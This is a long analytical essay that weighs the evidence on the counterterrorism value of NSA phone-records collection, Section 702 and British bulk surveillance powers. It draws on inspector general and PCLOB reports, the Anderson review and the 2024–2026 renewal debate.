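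Missing records may make the success rate look lower than it was. Headquarters had filtered out 28 percent of the sampled tips as unimportant before they reached a field office, and field offices had reported no result for another 22 percent. The analysts counted all of these as not significant. Leaving out the tips with no reported result raises the success rate to about 1.5 percent, and leaving out the filtered ones as well raises it to 2.4 percent. The study also missed much of the value of tips that agents could use at their own discretion, which often concerned people already under investigation. Even so, better records seem unlikely to have produced a high success rate.

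A program can be useful even if few of its tips produce significant results. Robert Mueller, the FBI director, told the inspectors general that a low "percentage of hits" would not make him dismiss the program. FBI leaders relied partly on the first study when they judged the program to be "of value". At a rate of 1.2 percent, a thousand tips would produce twelve significant results, and one of those could matter a great deal. But the other 988 tips would take up agents' time, and many would lead the FBI to collect personal information about people with no connection to terrorism.

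### What agents made of the tips

Agents following up a phone tip usually searched government and commercial databases for the number and sometimes interviewed the person who used it. Most tips turned out to have nothing to do with terrorism. None of the agents interviewed could recall opening an investigation as a result of these checks, or name an investigation in their office in which the tips had played a significant role.

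Interviews in Seattle showed that several of the suspicious foreign calls had come from stores abroad that sold prepaid phone service. The callers had no phone at home and were often relatives of the people they were calling. A terrorism suspect might well have used the same number, so the NSA's intelligence could be accurate even when the American who received the call was of no interest.

Supervisors in the field complained that the tips lacked the detail needed to tell which were urgent. One said that headquarters had turned the field offices into "insurance carriers", responsible for every lead, however thin. A headquarters manager described the feedback from the field as "You're sending us garbage." The FBI team that worked at the NSA was much more enthusiastic. Several of its members said the tips had exposed unknown suspects, but they could not identify a case in which this had happened.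 Other officials called the program "one tool of many".

These interviews are better evidence about ordinary tips than about rare successes. The investigators visited only two field offices, Detroit and Seattle, and agents elsewhere may have had better results. The NSA's inspector general also reported a judgment that something the program produced "probably saved more lives" than any of its other information. The government deleted the description of it, so outsiders cannot assess the claim.

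A court procedure provided a more systematic check. From March 2004, the FISA court's presiding judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, required the FBI to compare the phone numbers and email addresses in its terrorism wiretap applications with Stellar Wind reports. If one appeared in both, the government had to show that the FBI had learned of it independently or would inevitably have discovered it. These conditions were close to the tests of whether a contribution was unique and whether it passed the but-for test. An FBI lawyer said the bureau already knew of the number or address in nearly every instance, and the inspectors general found no case in which the requirement had kept the FBI from getting a wiretap.

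The lawyers had an incentive to find another source, because their application might fail without one. The procedure also covered only people the FBI wanted to wiretap, so it provides little evidence about tips that helped in other ways. But if Stellar Wind had regularly been the only way to find important suspects, the requirement should have caused more problems.

The review also found an early example of an agency claiming too much. The NSA recommended that the FBI cite a particular investigation as a Stellar Wind success, and the FBI included it in briefing materials for its leaders. When asked, the FBI's counterterrorism division said no reporting from the program had factored into the investigation. The Justice Department's inspector general thought the program might still have played an indirect part. He concluded overall that it had "generally played a limited role" in the FBI's counterterrorism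 work but had value in some cases.

### The replacement program and its fifteen reports

Congress ended bulk collection with the USA FREEDOM Act, which passed the House with 338 votes and the Senate with 67. President Obama signed it on June 2, 2015, and the NSA stopped bulk collection at the end of November. Under the new call detail records program, phone companies kept the records. The government had to show the FISA court a reasonable suspicion about a specific phone number or other identifier. The companies then supplied the call records for that identifier and for the numbers in contact with it, known as the first and second hops.

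The new program was much narrower but still large. The government obtained 94 court orders from 2016 through 2018 and collected about 1.1 billion records, including duplicates, according to a February 2020 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. FCW, a trade publication on government technology, reported that 11 targets yielded more than 434 million records in 2018 alone. That is about 39 million per target, which shows how quickly the second hop increases the number of records collected.

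The NSA produced 15 intelligence reports from all of this in four years. It told the Board that this was "extremely low", and that a program of similar duration and cost should produce thousands or tens of thousands. Over the same period it issued 12,474 reports based on Section 702 that contained information about Americans, and more that did not. The NSA said it had allowed for the fact that a program that collects content will produce more reports than one that collects only call records.

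The FBI later checked what the 15 reports had added. Eleven repeated information already in its files, two repeated information it had obtained by other legal means, and two contained new information. According to Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Call Detail*, one of the last two led the FBI to vet a person and take no further action. The other contained new information about a phone number the authorities already knew, and the FBI opened a foreign intelligence investigation. The program had cost about $100 million, or roughly $50 million for each report with new information.

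At least three of the reports could not have prevented the attacks they covered, because the NSA wrote them afterwards. One followed a machete attack that wounded four people at a restaurant in Columbus, Ohio, in February 2016, and two followed the mass shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando that June. These reports may still have been useful, since searching an attacker's contacts can reveal an accomplice. Other reports described the contacts of suspected Islamic State supporters and similar targets.

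Even the 15 reports may overstate what the program produced. They mixed its records with data that the NSA had collected under other laws, so a unique fact in a report could have come from one of those other sources. The report behind the FBI's new investigation, for instance, combined first-hop call records with relevant information from another legal authority. The Board could not tell from most of the reports what would have been missing without the program.

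### Why the NSA stopped

The data were also unreliable. In 2018 the NSA found that phone companies had been sending it some records it had no authority to receive. It could not separate these from the rest, so in May it began deleting every record it had collected under the program since 2015. It suspended the program in early 2019. That August the director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, told senators that the NSA had weighed the program's intelligence value against its costs and the problems with the data.

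The NSA also told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that phone metadata was unlikely to show a suspect's whole social network, since people communicate in other ways too. A separate statement in the Board's report attributed part of the poor output to changes in technology. These changes complicate any comparison with the older program, because a phone database could have been more useful in 2006, when suspects had fewer alternatives to an ordinary call, than in 2018.

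An agency's decision to give up a program is unusually good evidence about the program's value, because the agency knows more than its critics and usually wants to keep its powers. It is not conclusive here, because a useful program can still be too expensive or too hard to run lawfully. The Trump administration also asked Congress to renew the legal authority permanently, as FCW reported. It wanted to be able to restart a program that the NSA did not then think worth running. Congress let the authority lapse in March 2020.

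### Why the end of bulk collection is a weak test

No official appears to have publicly identified an attack after 2015 that the bulk database would have prevented. This adds slight support to the Board's earlier finding that the program had made no concrete difference.

Terrorist attacks are too rare and irregular for a small change in their number to stand out. Suppose the United States averages five attacks a year with the phone program in place, and the program prevents one more every five years. In the four years after a shutdown, the expected number of attacks rises from 20 to 20.8. If attacks occur independently, the actual number will typically differ from the average by four or five through chance alone, which is enough to hide an increase of 0.8.

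The timing of a single attack is no more informative. On December 2, 2015, days after bulk collection ended, a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The bulk program had been running in the months before the attack and had not led investigators to the couple. Anyone who blames the shutdown would have to explain what a search in the last few days would have revealed.

After bulk collection ended, the government could still request a suspect's records from phone companies, wiretap him with a court order and monitor foreigners under Section 702. Until 2019 it also had the replacement program. If those tools could do the same work, ending bulk collection would have no visible effect. This supports the case against the bulk program, because the Board had found that other tools could replace it, but it does not show that the government could have done without phone records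 altogether.

Finally, even the agencies may not notice what they lose when a program ends. Investigators who fail to find an accomplice may never learn that a larger database contained his number, so officials could have been unable to name a harm even if there was one. However, the FBI often reconstructs a plotter's contacts after an attack, which gives it a chance to notice that old call records would have helped.

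### What seven years of zero can rule out

The Cato Institute has written that phone-records collection "never stopped a terrorist attack on the United States". The Board was slightly more cautious, reporting only that it had found no such case in seven years of bulk collection. Simple statistics can show how much we can conclude from finding no cases.

Suppose that successes occur at random, independently of one another, at an average rate of *r* a year. The number in a given period then follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, and the probability of seeing none in seven years is e^(−7*r*). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none, one can set this probability at 5 percent:

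e^(−7*r*) = 0.05, so 7*r* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/7 ≈ 0.43.

If the true rate were above about 0.43 successes a year, or one every two years and four months, the chance of a record with no successes would be less than 5 percent. Statisticians would therefore reject such rates at the 95 percent level. This doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that the true rate is lower, because that probability also depends on how plausible each rate was before considering the record.

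| If the program's true success rate were | Chance of no successes in seven years |
|---|---|
| One every 30 years | 79% |
| One every 10 years | 50% |
| One every 2 years and 4 months | 5% |
| One a year | 0.09% |
| Two dozen in seven years | About 1 in 26 billion |

The record is therefore strong evidence against the claim, made by some members of Congress in 2013, that phone records had stopped dozens of plots. It is also strong evidence against the more modest idea that all twelve phone-records cases were plots that only the program could have stopped. But it can't rule out that the program would prevent one large attack every few decades. To reject a rate of one every 30 years in the same way, the program would have needed to run for about 90 years without a success. The record is therefore consistent with the comparison to fire insurance, but it offers no evidence that the program would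 ever have prevented such an attack.

If Basaaly Moalin's case counts as a success, although he was not planning an attack, the record contains one success instead of none. The highest rate compatible with the record at the 95 percent level then rises from 0.43 to about 0.68 a year, still far below the rate implied by dozens of successes in seven years.

This reasoning assumes that someone would have recorded any success. If the agencies noticed only half of the successes, the limit doubles to about 0.86 a year. Two dozen real successes would be compatible with a record of none only if the agencies had overlooked at least seven out of every eight.

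Small contributions could plausibly have gone unrecorded. The inspectors general found that no agency except the FBI had systematically tracked how it used Stellar Wind reports, and FBI field offices did not have to report what became of the tips until October 2004. Record-keeping was still poor years later. Neither the NSA nor the FBI could find any feedback written at the time about whether the replacement program's 15 reports had been useful.

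A foiled attack, however, is much harder to overlook than a useful phone number, because it normally leaves behind arrests, evidence and agents who worked on the case. The agencies also had strong reasons to look, since they had to persuade the FISA court to keep renewing the program, and in 2013 they searched their files for successes to keep Congress from ending it. They are unlikely to have overlooked most of the plots the program stopped.

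Neither the list of cases nor the calculation covers deterrence. In a document prepared for Congress in 2007, the FBI argued that it should also get credit for "plots that never formed" because its investigations had disrupted them. A terrorist who gave up because he feared surveillance, or because agents had questioned him about a phone call, might leave no sign of what he had intended. But before June 2013 the public did not know that the NSA was collecting nearly everyone's call records under Section 215, so fear of this program can't have deterred many people.

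The calculation also assumes a steady rate, which is a simplification. Plots can come in clusters, and the program changed as the NSA altered its search rules and, by early 2014, reportedly collected only about 30 percent of call records. If the program would have succeeded mainly during a rare wave of attacks, seven quieter years are weaker evidence than the calculation implies. The earlier Stellar Wind years cannot be counted as four more years without a foiled plot, because the FBI's studies counted identified terrorists, deportations and informants, not foiled plots.

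## Reviews that found real value: Section 702 and British bulk powers

The Board's report on Section 702, published on July 2, 2014, was much more favorable than its report on phone records, published less than six months earlier. This time the members agreed that the program had uncovered terrorists and plots unknown to the government. Two years later, a British reviewer who could also read classified files found three forms of bulk collection useful, including one that resembled the NSA's phone program.

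### About thirty first leads

PCLOB examined roughly 50 to 55 cases. Most came from the agencies' list of 54, and officials supplied others later. In about 30 cases, Section 702 led the government to a terrorist operative or plot it had not known about. In about 20, it helped an existing investigation. By the Board's rough count, the cases produced well over 100 arrests for terrorism-related offenses. About 15 of the cases had a connection to the United States, while about 40 concerned only people and plots abroad.

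The Board did not say how many plots the authorities had disrupted. In most cases, the Board said, the NSA discovered a specific plot while monitoring someone the government had reason to think was involved in terrorism. In a short, intensive investigation, the authorities then identified and arrested the other plotters. Some cases produced only a warning or were still open.

These figures support Alexander's claim at Black Hat that Section 702 had provided the initial tip in about half of the cases. They also suggest that counts based on public records miss many such tips. If Section 702 provided the first lead as often in the roughly 15 cases with a US nexus as in the rest, about nine of those investigations began with it, compared with the four that Bergen and colleagues had found.

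But at least one of the 30 or so first leads to an "operative" led to supporters of al-Qaeda who had no active plot. The Board described two cases in detail, Zazi's and Ouazzani's, and confirmed that Section 702 had exposed both men. It also wrote that the idea of bombing the New York Stock Exchange had already been "abandoned" when the FBI learned of Ouazzani's associates.

More than a quarter of all the NSA's reports on international terrorism included information from Section 702, a measure that did not depend on the agencies' choice of cases. The share had risen every year since 2008, and the agency was sending out hundreds of these reports a month. This is not a count of foiled plots, and much of the material described how terrorist groups were organized or where their members were. Still, analysts probably would not have relied on Section 702 so heavily if it mostly repeated what they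 already had.

### Why Section 702 did better than phone records

Phone records mostly duplicated information the FBI had or could request, because the bureau was usually already investigating the suspect. Section 702 let the NSA read the messages of people abroad whom no American police force was tracking, so the agency could discover unknown people who wrote to them, as Zazi did.

The Board thought it "perhaps unsurprising" that the program produced so much, because the NSA used it only to monitor particular people the government already knew something about.

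The alternative to Section 702, an ordinary FISA court order, was also slower than a request for phone records. The government must show probable cause that the target is an agent of a foreign power, such as a terrorist group, and a senior official must certify that normal investigative techniques could not reasonably obtain the information. Justice Department lawyers draft the application and check its facts, and the process often takes weeks. In an emergency the attorney general can approve surveillance first, but needs the same factual basis and must apply to the court within seven days. Section 702 requires none of these steps for individual targets. The government had tens of thousands of targets in 2013 and could hardly have made separate applications for most of them.

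This is a good argument for the program as a whole but a weaker one for many of its successes. Most of those, like Zazi's case, began with someone the government already had reason to connect with terrorism, so it might have been able to get an ordinary order. The Board did not say in how many cases the government could have done so.

The NSA can also intercept foreigners' messages from outside the United States under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order that does not require the court's involvement. This sometimes captures the same messages as Section 702, so the government would still have obtained some of them without that law. The Board preferred Section 702 because collecting inside the country, with companies compelled to help, better protects the NSA's methods and makes it easier to prevent and correct mistakes.

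The Board also called the program "highly valuable" for purposes other than counterterrorism, such as tracking the spread of weapons of mass destruction, but it had not examined those uses as rigorously.

### The 2023 report and searches for Americans

On September 28, 2023, three months before Section 702 was due to expire, the Board, which by then had different members, published a second report on the law. According to Baker (2023), in *A Look at the PCLOB Report on Section 702*, the members all agreed that Congress should renew it, but they wrote three separate opinions totaling nearly 300 pages.

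They disagreed about reforms, especially for US person queries, in which an agency searches messages already collected using an American's name, number or address. *PCLOB's Split on FISA Section 702, Explained* (Marquis, 2023) reported that the majority wanted a court to approve the search terms before officials could see the results. The chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, went further and supported a warrant requirement, according to CyberScoop. The Board approved the report 3–2, with the Republican members dissenting, whereas the 2014 report had been unanimous, according to IAPP's *PCLOB report further divides FISA Section 702 reauthorization talks*. The majority believed that privacy risks "can be reduced while preserving the program's value". In April 2026, by contrast, the Board's staff worried that the FBI was running too few US person queries and that this could affect its ability to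 detect threats, Nextgov reported.

The successes counted in 2014 do not settle this argument. The FBI could not have searched for Zazi before the NSA intercepted his emails, because it did not have his name. A US person query starts with an American officials can already identify, so it resembles a search of the phone records more than the monitoring that exposed Zazi. Judging the value of these queries would require cases in which the query itself turned up something new.

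### A British test of four powers

In 2016 the British government was asking Parliament to pass the Investigatory Powers Bill, which would give its intelligence agencies clearer legal authority for collecting data in bulk. According to Liberty (2016), a civil liberties group, the government agreed to an independent review after pressure from campaigners, the opposition and a parliamentary committee. It appointed David Anderson, a barrister who was already its Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation. Anderson (2016), in *Report of the Bulk Powers Review*, considered four powers:

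| Power | What it allows | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk interception | Collecting international communications, including their content, as they travel | GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA |
| Bulk acquisition | Obtaining phone and internet companies' communications data, without content | GCHQ and MI5, the domestic security service |
| Bulk equipment interference | Hacking into many devices abroad | Nobody yet |
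| Bulk personal datasets | Keeping and searching databases about large numbers of people, most of them of no interest | GCHQ, MI5 and MI6, the foreign intelligence service |

He had about two months, and security vetting alone takes about six, so he chose three people who already had clearance. Bob Nowill had been GCHQ's director of technology and engineering until 2005, Gordon Meldrum had been director of intelligence at the National Crime Agency, and Cathryn McGahey was a barrister who had challenged secret evidence on behalf of suspects. They studied some 60 cases and questioned about 85 intelligence officials, checking the officials' accounts against reports written at the time.

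The agencies supplied the cases, but Anderson also asked for their internal papers on how useful the powers were, including any that damaged their argument. He was told that the request was unprecedented. The agencies gave him many unredacted papers, some of which mentioned failures. The papers were a valuable check because officials had written many of them to set priorities rather than to persuade an outsider.

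Anderson put the burden of proof on the government. He asked whether a power had made a "significant contribution" to identifying a threat, understanding it or acting against it, which is a version of the contribution standard. He thought it "unduly simplistic" to insist that a power must have averted an incident or led to an arrest, since almost every operation combines several kinds of intelligence. For the cases they examined closely, he and his team also asked the harder question of whether a less intrusive method would have produced a similar result, how long it would have taken and whether it would have put anyone in danger.

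### What the team found

Bulk interception received the most favourable assessment. Anderson judged it to be of "vital utility", and it supplied data for just under half of GCHQ's intelligence reports and more than half of those on terrorism. GCHQ uses it in two ways. In one, computers compare internet traffic with a list of known phone numbers and email addresses in near real time and discard whatever does not match. In the other, GCHQ keeps a selection of the traffic for more complex searches, which can find people whose numbers and addresses it does not have.

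After a kidnapping in Afghanistan, GCHQ used data about communications to locate the hostages within 72 hours. It then intercepted content showing that their lives were in immediate danger, which prompted a successful military rescue. Anderson concluded that one or more of the hostages would very probably have died without bulk interception. After attacks in France, analysts used the same power to sort through some 1,600 leads. Individual requests to foreign companies would have taken much longer.

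In the most important terrorism case for the but-for test, GCHQ analyzed patterns of behavior and identified an Islamist cell that Anderson believed the agencies would not otherwise have found. He wrote that this had averted a very real threat of a mass-casualty attack. Because the analysts did not start from a known suspect's email account, the case has no close counterpart in either version of the American evidence. During the review, the team did not see the documents or question the officials involved, but Anderson had received details of the case for an earlier report and McGahey knew it well from previous work.

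Anderson also pressed GCHQ on why it did not get a targeted warrant once it knew a suspect's number or address. Officials answered that this often would not work abroad. A foreign company might refuse to cooperate or take too long, targeted interception was not feasible in some places where targets were, and the internet splits messages into packets that can travel by different routes. They also said there were too many targets. Anderson accepted this, though he thought encryption was slowly making bulk interception less useful, except for defending against cyberattacks.

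The evidence for bulk acquisition concerned speed more than unique information. MI5 supplied 25 cases and GCHQ only one of its own, in which it had combined the data with intercepted messages. After the failed car bombings in London and the attack on Glasgow airport in 2007, MI5 used the data to learn quickly about those responsible and to help the police deal with the threat of further attacks. In another case, it soon found that the person behind a threat was a known hoaxer. MI5 managers told the team that without bulk powers they would find another way to act against a threat when they had to, but that the powers were crucial for learning enough in time.

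Anderson accepted that bulk acquisition had helped disrupt terrorist operations and so had "almost certainly" saved lives. He was careful not to say that it alone had made any prosecution possible. When he asked how much more time and money other methods would have taken, MI5 replied that it was difficult if not impossible to say precisely, and he reached no firm conclusion. He also warned that the advantage might not last. The bill provided for a filter that would let officials search several companies' databases together, and if engineers could make it work as well as a single database, the government would have less reason to hold the data itself.

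Bulk personal datasets helped the agencies identify people about whom they knew only a few details. MI5 used them to pick out one extremist from about 27,000 candidates. MI6 told Anderson's team that it could recruit agents without such databases, as it had for many years, but that this would be slower and riskier. Sending an existing agent to confirm someone's identity, for example, could take weeks and put the agent in danger. Anderson had "no hesitation" in finding the datasets useful.

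He was more cautious about bulk equipment interference. No agency had used it, so the evidence consisted of two narrower hacking operations against extremists in Syria and several hypothetical examples. He found a "distinct (though not yet proven)" operational case for it. The agencies' papers showed that even targeted hacking had sometimes made computers fail, and he wanted especially strict oversight because bulk hacking could do the same on a larger scale.

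The review team asked about failures and found plenty of records of legal and technical errors, but almost nothing on how often a search was a waste of time. Managers said that if one search did not answer an analyst's question, the analyst would try others until something worked. Anderson had the impression that the agencies considered bulk interception so obviously useful that they had never felt the need to measure its failure rate. His cases are therefore good evidence that the powers can work, but they do not show how often, as the FBI did when it found that 1.2 percent of Stellar Wind tips were significant.

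### Why Anderson did not apply the phone-records finding

Bulk acquisition looks much like the Section 215 program, because in both the government builds a central database of communications data. British critics had cited the Board's report as evidence that bulk powers had little use. Anderson discussed the report with Dempsey, then a member of the Board, and did not question the Board's conclusion about the American program. But he gave several reasons why that conclusion did not apply to Britain.

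The British data could include emails, texts and internet calls as well as ordinary phone calls, and could show where a phone had been. The NSA's records reportedly covered less than a third of American calls. British analysts could run more complicated searches than the NSA's contact chaining, including in espionage and weapons cases. They also used the data far more often. MI5 made 20,042 applications for data in 2015, while the NSA used about 300 seeds in 2012. The British agencies kept the records for only a year, compared with five years at the NSA, so they evidently did not rely on a long history.

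Most of these differences are relevant, but the figures on use are weaker evidence than they seem. Analysts may search a database often because it is convenient, and Anderson himself wrote that the agencies' use of a power does not directly prove its utility. It may matter more that MI5 could look up a number during its own investigation, whereas the NSA was passing leads to another agency.

Anderson saw a much closer American equivalent to bulk interception in Section 702, which the Board had praised. He argued that GCHQ's method of matching traffic against known addresses was very similar to collection under Section 702, so his finding on that method agrees with the Board's. His case of the Islamist cell goes further, because it supports searching for people the agencies have not yet identified.

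Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the tests themselves:

| | The Board on phone records | The Board on Section 702 | Anderson on British powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the cases? | US intelligence agencies | US intelligence agencies | British intelligence agencies, though he also requested unfavorable internal papers |
| What counted as success? | A concrete difference to the outcome | Starting or supporting an investigation | A significant contribution at any stage |
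| Did the reviewers examine alternatives? | Yes, for each of the twelve cases | Yes, but mostly in general terms | Yes, in the cases they studied closely |
| What did they publish? | Four named cases and a count by type of value | Two named cases and rounded totals | Short, anonymous summaries of most cases |

The American phone program would have done fairly well on Anderson's first question, because it had contributed to all twelve of its cases and he counted ruling out a line of inquiry as a benefit. But it would have done badly on his second, since the FBI could have obtained nearly all of the same information with targeted requests. The British verdict on bulk acquisition depends on his answer to that second question, which is the hardest part for outsiders to check.

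### What critics said

Liberty argued in a detailed submission to the review that targeted methods would have been enough. It said that in one terrorism case the government had published, GCHQ could have intercepted known suspects' communications and then followed their contacts. Anderson replied that the extremists had been switching between means of communication, a detail the government had left out. Following contacts on one service would not have revealed an unknown email address on another. Liberty also suggested that investigators could search a suspect's bank records for the purchase of a new phone. Anderson thought this might sometimes work but would be far slower, and Liberty accepted that it might not identify the phone.

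To counter cyberattacks, Liberty recommended better security and encryption instead of interception. Anderson agreed that these had a role, but cited a case in which banks already knew about some malware and GCHQ still had to use intercepted data to find it on a nationally important network.

These are reasonable answers, but the critics had only a few sentences about each case to work from. Anderson agreed with Liberty that some of the public examples had too little detail to analyze, and his summaries had to leave out much of what had convinced him. *David Anderson publishes his Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016), from Big Brother Watch, a group that campaigns against mass surveillance, nevertheless called his review the most detailed examination of the powers.

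William Binney, a former technical director at the NSA, told Parliament that bulk collection had cost lives by burying analysts in data. He wanted agencies to select what they needed as early as possible and throw away the rest. Two former GCHQ officials disagreed, and one of them, David Wells, compared the agencies' databases to Google, which gives better answers because it has more to search. Anderson sided with the two officials after seeing GCHQ's filters at work, although he accepted Binney's point that analysts work better with less material. Binney's knowledge was out of date because he had left the NSA in 2001, but the FBI agents who complained about useless Stellar Wind tips had described a similar problem a few years later.

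Anderson called bulk acquisition "crucial", but he did not decide whether the bulk powers justified the loss of privacy, because the government had reserved that question for Parliament. He warned that a power should not become law just because it is useful, writing that "that way lies a police state". The Board was free to weigh privacy against usefulness when it considered phone records, so its majority could accept that the program had some value and still recommend ending it.

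## Claims made in the fight to renew Section 702, 2024 to 2026

By 2026, officials defending Section 702 cited the share of the government's intelligence that drew on the program and briefly described individual successes. They had mostly stopped counting foiled plots. In April 2024, Congress had renewed the law for two years, adding new rules for FBI searches but no warrant requirement, so the argument resumed as the April 20, 2026 deadline approached.

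Many of these claims appear in the staff report that PCLOB published on April 2, 2026. The staff concluded of Section 702 that the country is "safer with it than without it", much as the Board had in 2014 and 2023. But they supported this mainly with percentages and with examples from the agencies, whereas in its 2014 review the Board had sorted about 50 cases by what the program added to each.

### Shares of reports

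| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 59% in 2024, 63% in 2025 | Articles in the President's Daily Brief, the president's regular intelligence summary, that contained Section 702 information from the NSA |
| 24% in both years | NSA intelligence reports to which Section 702 contributed |
| 70% | CIA successes against the spread of advanced weapons that the agency's director credited to Section 702 |
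| 90% | Successful CIA interdictions of synthetic drugs that he credited to Section 702 |

The first two rows measure how often Section 702 information is used. Suppose 63 of every 100 articles in the brief contain it. If analysts could have written 60 of those just as well from other sources, the program made a difference to three articles. If they could have done so for only ten, it made a difference to 53. The published figure would be 63 percent in both cases.

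These figures still have an advantage over a list of successes, because they cover all the articles or reports in a year, so the agencies could not pick the best ones. Space in the president's brief is also limited, so someone thought the information worth his attention. A program used this heavily very likely contributes something. But neither figure shows how many plots the authorities stopped, or even how many of the articles were about terrorism.

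The CIA's figures, which Director John Ratcliffe gave the House Intelligence Committee in March 2025, seem stronger because they concern results. PCLOB's staff wrote both that Section 702 was "responsible for" 90 percent of the drug interdictions and that it provided information "supporting" them. The first wording suggests that the interdictions would have failed without the program, while the second means only that it contributed. The report also does not say how many interdictions there were or how many shipments got through, so the percentage does not show how many successes the program contributed to.

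The date of the testimony makes the drug figure harder to interpret. Congress did not allow the government to use Section 702 specifically against drug trafficking until 2024, and the FISA court was still ruling on the necessary certification in February and April 2025. Most of the information behind the 90 percent figure therefore probably came from foreigners whom the NSA was monitoring for other reasons. Someone targeted as a foreign official may also discuss drugs, but most people would not assume from the figure that the information was collected this way.

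As in 2013, others used stronger wording when they repeated the claim. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the news site anoni.net, cites NPR's account of the government's position that more than 60 percent of the brief "relies on" Section 702. The staff had written only that the articles "contained" Section 702 information.

### Where the examples came from

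The staff report gives 13 examples of the program's value, all of which came from the agencies, according to its footnotes. Seven came from "vignettes" that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence provided on February 20, about six weeks before publication. Four came from the FBI's public web page about the law, and two came from the FBI's correspondence with the staff.

Only a few of the examples describe a specific attack that the authorities stopped. In others, the information helped the FBI warn a former senior official that Iranian hackers had been researching him, or contributed to the detention abroad of an al-Qaeda member who had access to fraudulent travel documents. These results are useful, but they are the kind that the agencies would have listed as success stories in 2013.

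The agencies also supplied the cases in 2014, but the Board at least counted how many began with Section 702. The 2026 staff wrote that some operations showed "unique value" but did not identify them. The staff received classified briefings and documents, and sent a longer classified version to Congress and the White House. They may therefore have tested the examples more thoroughly than the footnotes suggest, but the public version does not show whether they did.

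### A report without a vote

The Board needs three members to conduct official business, and in April 2026 it had one. President Trump had removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican who had been an assistant attorney general in his first administration. According to Eddington, a district court found the removals unlawful and ordered the government to reinstate them. The government appealed, and in April 2026 the appeals court was waiting for the Supreme Court to decide *Trump v. Slaughter*, another case about the president's power to fire members of independent agencies.

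The report was issued without a vote by a quorum of the Board, according to its first footnote. A Board spokesperson defended it to Nextgov, saying that the Board "continues to produce professional staff reports" under rules its members adopted in October 2024, when they still had a quorum. The members also approved this project that December.

This is a fair answer to the charge that Williams had no authority to publish, but not to the complaint that no other member was left to disagree with her. In 2023, members with access to the same secrets wrote three separate opinions, so readers could see which conclusions they disputed. "This is not a real PCLOB report, it's a BethCLOB report," said Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group.

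Senator Ron Wyden told reporters that the report "says Trump needs to do more warrantless spying on Americans". That is an exaggeration. The staff thought FBI searches had declined partly because the new rules were deterring unnecessary ones, but worried that agents were also avoiding appropriate searches because of paperwork, repeated audits and fear for their careers.

Wyden's other objection is more serious. He said the report had left out a secret interpretation of Section 702 that affects Americans' privacy, although the Board had discussed it in a classified annex in 2023. He has some credibility on this subject. In 2011 he warned that the government had secretly reinterpreted the PATRIOT Act, and two years later the Snowden documents revealed the bulk collection of phone records. But the omission concerns privacy and has little bearing on whether Section 702 stops attacks.

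Eddington mainly criticized a CIA fact sheet and a booklet from several agencies, which came out a week after the staff report. He thought their claims about prevented attacks ranged from "needs caveats" to "never independently verified". The successes listed in the fact sheet included drug seizures, warnings about North Korean ransomware and a raid on a Mexican drug lord. Eddington argued that the documents treated any contribution to a national security operation as though it had stopped an attack on the United States. He wrote that in nearly 18 years, the public record contained one well-documented case of that kind, Zazi's.

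Eddington was right about the mixing of categories and the lack of an outside check, but his count of one is a poor estimate of the program's value. It leaves out attacks abroad, although Section 702 monitors foreigners abroad. It also leaves out classified cases, although the Board had reviewed about 15 with a connection to the United States by 2014. Eddington accepted that the files could contain more such cases, but pointed out that outsiders cannot verify them.

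### Searching for Americans

The main question before Congress is whether the government should need a warrant before it searches the collected messages for an American, as Wyden and other reformers want. Most of these figures do not help answer it, because the NSA could still monitor the same foreigners under a warrant rule, and their messages could continue to appear in the president's brief. To judge what would be lost under such a rule, one needs to know what searches for Americans, called US person queries, have achieved.

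The staff's best example is from 2023. The FBI identified an American or permanent resident who had researched specific infrastructure sites in the United States, and it searched the Section 702 data for information about him. Less than a month later, the FBI disrupted what PCLOB called a potentially imminent attack. Repeated searches helped agents keep up with him as his plot developed and he switched between communications platforms.

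This case is better evidence for the queries than Zazi's, because the searches themselves produced useful intelligence. But the FBI had already identified the man, and the staff claimed only that the searches "contributed" to the investigation. They wrote more generally that queries had helped avert threats "in part". The published account does not explain what agents would have missed without the searches, or whether they could have obtained a warrant for the later ones.

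The first search is the harder case for reformers. According to the staff, agents often run a search to find out whether a lead deserves an investigation. At that stage they may not have enough evidence for a warrant, and the search may be how they would get that evidence. The staff also emphasized searches for Americans who may be victims of foreign hackers. A warrant rule would hinder those searches less if it exempted people who consented.

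According to the FBI's own figures, its US person queries fell 87 percent, from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025. If ordinary queries often stopped attacks, a drop that large should have caused the FBI to miss some threats. Yet the staff's summary of its findings warned only that the FBI "could" miss threats and cited none that it had missed. This is only weak evidence for the reformers, because agents probably gave up the least promising searches first and a missed connection can go unnoticed. But it does suggest that tens of thousands of the earlier searches were not essential.

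The number then rose by about a third between 2024 and 2025. "Sensitive" queries, which involve people or groups such as politicians, journalists and religious organizations, increased from 227 to 839. Wyden said the FBI had refused to explain this increase. In February 2025, a federal district court ruled that searching for Americans in Section 702 data generally requires a warrant. The ruling was still on appeal in April 2026.

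### The plot against Taylor Swift's concerts

The most prominent new success was the disruption of a plot to attack one of three concerts that the American singer Taylor Swift was due to give in Vienna in August 2024. Intelligence services from at least three countries were involved, and their accounts show how hard it is to assign credit.

PCLOB's staff wrote that Section 702 had helped US agencies "discover and thwart" an Islamic State-inspired attack on a high-profile concert in Europe, and had enabled foreign police to identify, monitor and arrest the plotters. Their source was one of the intelligence director's vignettes. They did not name the concert, but the CIA's fact sheet, as Eddington noted, named Swift's concert in Vienna. The two descriptions almost certainly refer to the same plot.

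Austria's domestic intelligence service, the DSN, learned of the plot from a friendly foreign service, according to an Austrian Press Agency story on News.at, *Mossad in Verhinderung von Swift-Anschlag involviert* (2026). The story does not name that service. It could have been American, which would fit the US account, or from another country.

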